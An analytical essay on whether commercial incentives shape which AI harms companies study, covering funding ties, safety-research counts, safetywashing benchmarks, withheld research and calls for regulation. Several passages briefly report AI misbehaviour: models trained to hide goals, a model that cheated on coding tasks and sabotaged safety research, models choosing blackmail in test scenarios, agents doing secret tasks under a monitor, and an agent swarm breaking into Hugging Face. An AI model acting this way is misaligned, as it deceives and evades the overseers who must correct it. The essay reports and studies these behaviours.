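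The study also found that company ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, which often tests why people pass on false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure affects users. This fits a worry that companies would rather study users' choices than their own designs. But ties were about as common as usual in papers on mental health, which is among the most embarrassing subjects for these companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they can't show that money changed what anyone studied. Researchers who want to run an experiment on sharing may need a platform's help more than those who model networks.

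### Who pays the critics

The funders of organisations that criticise AI companies have their own aims. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI's members as wanting to reduce developers' control over the technology. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* says the initiative is also designed to shape public conversations about AI. A researcher who finds that companies are doing a good job would be less useful for those aims.

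Foundations with an interest in AI accountability also funded Strauss and colleagues' study of companies' published research. That is a reason to look carefully at the study's choices, such as its search terms, but it doesn't make the counts wrong, and anyone can check them against the papers. The team misread its own 4 per cent figure in a way that made companies look worse, although people make such mistakes without any funder's encouragement.

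Partnership on AI has potential conflicts of interest through its ties to both developers and funders. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found it, and the campaign group Access Now left because it saw no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes. Partnership on AI has now also received $500,000 from Humanity AI. Its finding that developers publish no research on how they source labour is more convincing because it comes from a group with such close ties to them.

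Funders of AI safety have financial ties to the industry too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, announced in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Schmidt now funds AI safety research through Schmidt Sciences, and the Center, now called Macroscopic, expects to give about $100 million this year. Money made from investing in Anthropic, which presents itself as cautious, may therefore pay for research into the dangers that make caution valuable. But the investors' grants don't always serve their financial interests. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development and laws that would hold developers liable for harm, either of which could reduce the value of an AI company.

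More of this money may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. That figure covers all causes, and AI safety would get only part of it. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A crash could then shrink outside research just as the companies were cutting their own. The Ford Foundation would be better placed to keep funding research, because its $16 billion endowment long predates the AI boom.

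## Whether commercial incentives explain the gaps

A company controls its own researchers much more directly than it controls the people it gives grants to. If commercial incentives distort the study of AI harms, the effect should therefore be clearest inside the companies. But commercial incentives can seem to explain anything a company does. A critic can say that a developer studies a harm to look responsible or ignores it for fear of a lawsuit. Testing the idea means working out beforehand what companies would do if commercial incentives guided them, and what they would do if something else did.

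### Six explanations and their predictions

If commercial incentives drive research, companies should favour work that improves their products, protects their reputation or helps them meet regulations, and avoid work that creates legal liability or threatens revenue. There are at least five other explanations, each with its own predictions.

| Explanation | Companies should study more | Companies should study less | What would count against it |
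|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentives | Harms whose solution helps sales, reputation or compliance | Harms that create liability or have no bearing on sales | Costly work that exposes a product's faults without any outside pressure |
| Severity | Dangers that could kill very many people | Mild or reversible harms | Heavy work on one severe danger and none on another |
| Beliefs of founders and staff | Dangers that worried them before they had a product | Harms outside that tradition | Companies with very different founders choosing the same subjects |
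| Measurability | Harms with a ready test | Harms that are hard to score | Neglect of a harm that is cheap to measure |
| Technical expertise | Problems that engineers can study with models and code | Problems that need clinicians, economists or interviews | Companies quickly hiring the missing experts when a lawsuit arrives |
| Confidentiality | Anything, though they publish only what is safe to share | Nothing in particular | Internal records with the same gaps as the publications |

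Several of these explanations often predict the same thing. For example, profit and fear of extinction both give developers a reason to do alignment research. The useful cases for telling two explanations apart are those where they predict opposite things.

### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The papers came from the companies' websites and a preprint server, and those from the server were included only if the first author worked at one of the three companies. The study assigns each paper to the best-fitting of eleven approaches to preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. It also discusses how each approach would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.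 It gives no ratings, so "strong" and "weak" in the table only summarise that discussion.

| Approach | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers) | 31 (39%) | Strong: chatbots become more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour) | 19 (24%) | Indirect: attracts talent and may help with future rules |
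| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Strong: opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 (11%) | Strong: regulators increasingly want them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Weak: restraint could make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Strong: fewer false answers could open new markets |
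| Safety by design (safer alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 (3%) | Weak: any benefit is distant |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 (3%) | Moderate: helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models built to deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 (1%) | Negative: bad publicity, new rules and liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Mixed: useful, but blame for a failure is unclear |
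| Controlling untrusted AIs (safeguards that hold even if a model works against its developer) | 0 | Weak: little publicity and no relevant regulation |

All eleven approaches address severe dangers, so severity alone can't explain why one has 31 papers and another has none. Comparing them is therefore a better test of incentives than comparing research on weapons and labour, where severity differs much more. But the study deliberately excludes work on stereotypes, hate speech and privacy, so its results can't explain why companies neglect those subjects.

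The four approaches with strong incentives account for 53 of the 80 papers, although most of the 53 are about human feedback. Honest AI is one of two approaches that fit the incentives poorly. It has only three papers, even though a chatbot that stopped making things up would be worth a great deal. Delaney and colleagues say that work on one method, getting a model to output what it has learned but doesn't normally include in its answers, is often very theoretical and so less attractive to most companies. But they report promising early results for another method, which strengthens a model's internal patterns associated with honest answers, so difficulty may be only part of the reason there are so few papers.

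Commercial incentives also don't explain interpretability well, since it has many papers but only an indirect commercial benefit. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers. Their table lists 19, but 12 is a majority of either total. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain its lead better than incentives that all three companies share.

Beliefs may therefore matter more than the study allows for. Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of all three companies wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The researchers left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how these would affect the choice between approaches, and because companies may become more driven by profit as more money is at stake.

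The paper counts in the small categories can easily change. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published the study, still summarises an earlier version in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. An error in the researchers' code had excluded some relevant papers from that version, which had 61 papers and three empty categories. The corrected version has 80 papers and two empty categories.

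Secrecy could also change the ranking. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies withhold some robustness research because it would help attackers. If the companies published only half of their robustness papers, counting the unpublished half would bring robustness to 20 of 90 papers, or 22 per cent, and put it ahead of interpretability.

### How the forecast turned out

The researchers knew the counts when they analysed the incentives, so they could more easily find a commercial reason for whatever companies were doing. Their forecast is a fairer test of whether incentives explain the gaps. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain neglected, though they noted that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might continue with them, and that their search had missed relevant multi-agent work already under way at Google DeepMind.

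The forecast about model organisms was wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which it trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. That November it published a study in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers trained models on bad advice in narrow subjects, found that the models became malicious more generally, and traced the change to patterns inside them. There were at least three such papers in 2025, compared with one in the previous two and a half years.

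The forecast's caveat covers Anthropic's papers but not OpenAI's. Delaney and colleagues had good reason to expect companies to avoid this research, because a company that has demonstrated how its products might be unsafe is more likely to lose a negligence case if one of them later fails. Either the fear of liability was weaker than they thought, or something outweighed it. Misbehaviour may have become a product problem, since no customer wants an agent that sabotages code. Commercial incentives would then explain the research, but only in hindsight.

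The forecast about multi-agent safety was closer. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in December 2025, considers whether very capable AI could emerge from many limited agents working together. It proposes markets and rules for such agents but doesn't test them. The incentives changed in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect these risks partly because no developer would clearly be at fault, but in this case every agent belonged to OpenAI. If incentives matter, OpenAI should now be doing much more research on multi-agent safety, though papers usually take longer than five months to appear.

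Safety by design fits the forecast best. Google researchers published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, but their method puts a protective system around an ordinary language model and doesn't change how developers train such models. Companies' lack of interest is equally compatible with a focus on short-term profit and with an honest judgement that no alternative works well enough yet. The British government has put £59 million into one version of the idea, so supporters of safety by design don't depend on the companies for funding.

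Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to take up research on controlling untrusted models if outsiders showed it was promising. Anthropic researchers helped build SHADE-Arena, a 2025 test of whether an agent can carry out a secret task while another model watches it. Overall, the forecast was most accurate where it relied on usefulness and feasibility, and least accurate where it relied on fear of liability.

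### Safety scores that rise with capability

Incentives could also affect which results companies describe as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in its safety. The researchers, most of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, asked how many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) a developer could do well on simply by building a more capable model.

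They started with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into one number for each model:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's score on one benchmark after scaling and w is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses the weights that spread the models' overall scores out as much as possible. For these chat models, the resulting score captured 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. They give the correlations as percentages, so −100 per cent means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

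| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
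| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks designed to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated closely with general capability. For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A developer could therefore report better "truthfulness" after training a larger model on more data, without doing anything specific to improve truthfulness.

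The study shows that companies could engage in safetywashing, but it provides much less evidence that they do so deliberately. Ren and colleagues state that companies report such scores to appear responsible, but don't test this. In their main example, Google DeepMind presented results from part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety measure. The questions in that part contain enough information to answer correctly, and BBQ's creators included them to check comprehension. Google DeepMind may have wanted to look good or may just have used the benchmark carelessly. Ren and colleagues also blame researchers who describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and readers who assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, neither of which depends on a company's commercial motives.

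A direct test would compare the safety benchmarks that developers report at release with those they leave out. If companies choose flattering measures, scores on the reported benchmarks should improve more with capability. Sycophancy fits that pattern, since more capable models did worse on it and OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for it until after its sycophancy problem in April 2025. Biological weapons are an exception, because the leading developers adopted policies on this danger before California or the European Union required any, even though more capable models have more of the dangerous knowledge and so score worse.

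Readers quickly raised problems with the correlations in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). One commenter pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work done on them, so capability and safety could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. A developer could also change the correlation by choosing which models to include. Co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist.

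Later results support that caution. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The more capable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). When the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, and they couldn't establish from the data whether the relationship had really changed. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely.

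Wang and colleagues also found that similarly capable models from different developers could differ considerably in safety. After they adjusted for capability, the developer was associated with about a third of the variation in models' rankings on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on jailbreaks. The samples from each company were small, but the result suggests that safety depends on more than capability, and it may depend partly on what developers choose to work on.

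Safety scores can be misleading even when nobody has a motive to distort them. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues checked, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 real models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks measure risk. Poor measurement is therefore a serious alternative to commercial motives as an explanation for flattering results.

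### Research that companies held back

Evidence about what a company chose not to publish comes mostly from former employees, journalists and court documents, and it often concerns the subjects that companies neglect.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the bias they absorb from the internet. Google asked them to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standards. Gebru left during the dispute, and the two sides disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. The month she left, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked authors at least three times not to portray its technology negatively. Concern for quality might explain why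 Google objected to Gebru's paper, but it doesn't explain why the company asked for a more positive tone in others.

OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about jobs. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was under growing pressure to advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects but was also responsible for doing something about them.

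Meta is the best-documented case because lawsuits produced internal records, though the research was about social media rather than AI. According to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025, Meta ended a research project after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said the study's method was flawed. That criticism is partly reasonable, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better, but the obvious response would have been to run a better study.

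These accounts are a biased sample, because a researcher whose company publishes an embarrassing result has no reason to resign over it. Some people who left also had milder objections than their departures suggest. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, said limits on what he could publish were one reason he left in 2024, but he accepted that a company should have some limits.

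Commercial pressure affects research on future harms as well as present ones. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. If he was right, the pressure was reducing safety work as a whole, including work on extinction risk. Commercial pressure would then help explain why companies do too little safety research, but it would explain less well why they choose one harm over another.

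### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 raises the same question about motive. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said on 9 October that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported the dismissals a week earlier, adding that some of the material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

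Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it has not publicly explained what information it says they mishandled.

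Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. After a breach, a company has good reasons to protect security details, but also commercial reasons to control what an investigator learns about its failures. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people for equally serious disclosures that made it look good. OpenAI placed METR's assessors inside the company the following month, so it was not trying to exclude METR altogether, although by then it had bad publicity to repair.

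The dispute is also weak evidence about why companies study some harms and not others, because all three researchers worked on the safety of advanced AI, which OpenAI studies a great deal. They warned in their letter that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, colleagues who study other harms may also become less willing to disagree openly, but nobody has measured this.

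### Pauses and calls for regulation

The best evidence against a purely commercial explanation is that companies sometimes do things that cost them money. OpenAI paused for two weeks over Astra in August 2026. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. Its rivals could keep training during both pauses.

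A pause can still make commercial sense, because another breach like the one at Hugging Face could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. A careful executive who cared only about money might also have stopped. Both pauses came after that breach, when the commercial cost of a second one was unusually clear. A similar pause before any public incident would have been stronger evidence of concern for safety. No leading developer appears to have halted training over bias, privacy or labour, but those harms would rarely give it a reason to, since stopping a training run would not, for example, raise an underpaid labeller's wages.

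Leaders of AI companies have also asked governments to restrict their companies. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a new model to create its successor. OpenAI's leaders want developers to show that their safety measures work before they build more capable systems.

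David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term, associated with the economist George Stigler, describes an industry using regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can do this by supporting rules that hurt smaller rivals more. A $10 million audit is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion but 10 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

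Sacks had already proposed in September that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On this view, a developer that believes its models are dangerous can simply slow down.

However, slowing down is expensive if competitors don't follow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's pause to itself. The legal version would be four to six times as long. A company that sincerely wanted a longer pause could reasonably accept two weeks alone and ask for a law that imposed the rest on everyone. But a company that wanted to burden its rivals might ask for the same law, so the request doesn't reveal the motive.

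The campaign also has drawbacks. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes resistance from the president and Congress to the calls in September. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reports that by October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Amodei still repeated his proposals, which met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). His persistence is some evidence of conviction, although a company that markets itself as cautious also benefits from being consistent.

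Regulatory capture also can't easily explain which rules the companies request. Large developers could afford detailed reporting on bias, energy use and labour more easily than small ones, so a company that only wanted to burden rivals would have reason to support rules requiring it too. The companies' proposals concentrate on advanced models escaping control or improving themselves. That choice fits both their leaders' beliefs and a wish to avoid scrutiny of practices that already embarrass the companies.

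Companies' responses to actual legislation will reveal more about their motives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. A developer that mainly wanted one convenient national rule would likely oppose these bills or try to add a clause overriding state laws, while one that mainly feared its own technology would likely be more willing to accept them as they are.

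### Which predictions hold

Good evidence supports the prediction that companies favour research that improves their products. More papers covered human feedback than any other topic, and Anthropic quickly used its study of personal guidance to train its next model. Honesty is an exception, and technical difficulty may only partly explain why it has received so little research.

Reputation and regulation also matter, and the best evidence is the timing of OpenAI's changes. It added tests for emotional reliance after families sued, and it listed manipulation again in a document it wrote to meet legal requirements, though neither danger had suddenly become more severe or easier to measure.

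The evidence is mixed on whether fear of liability explains the gaps. Companies have held back unflattering research, but they have also built deceptive models and published the results. While a bereaved family was suing it, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning. Liability seems to affect what companies say and how they say it more reliably than it stops them from studying a harm.

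There is little evidence that companies avoid the subject of data labour because it threatens revenue, and paying labellers better would cost a large developer very little. Companies may ignore the subject because they gain nothing from studying it.

Among the rival explanations, severity explains why developers pay attention to weapons, but not why they treat equally severe dangers differently. Developers' beliefs explain some of that difference, particularly at Anthropic. Measurability helps explain why there are so many tests for toxic language, but not why companies have stopped reporting energy use that they know how to estimate. Companies can usually recruit the expertise they lack, as OpenAI did when it needed clinicians and found more than 170. They could be keeping a lot of robustness work confidential for security, but that reason does not apply to labellers' hourly wages, which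 would not help anyone attack a model.

The most informative comparison would be of developer attention before and after a change in incentives that doesn't affect the other explanations. New EU product liability rules will allow this comparison from 9 December 2026. They make it easier for people to claim compensation when defective software injures them, including through medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. The rules don't make psychological harm more severe or easier to measure, so if companies that sell in Europe then give it more attention, that would suggest liability is the reason.

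Comparing companies with universities would help account for wider changes in the field. Suppose the share of staff time spent on psychological harm rises from 4 to 9 per cent at companies and from 4 to 6 per cent at universities, while the share spent on discrimination rises from 4 to 5 per cent at both. The gap between the two subjects has grown by four percentage points at companies and one at universities, which leaves three points that wider changes can't explain.

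Companies have known about the rules since 2024, so the comparison should begin before then. It must also account for the American lawsuits over self-harm. It needs records of staff time as well as publications, because liability could lead a company to study a harm more but publish less about it. Developers are unlikely to release such records, but they could show them to an independent auditor in confidence.
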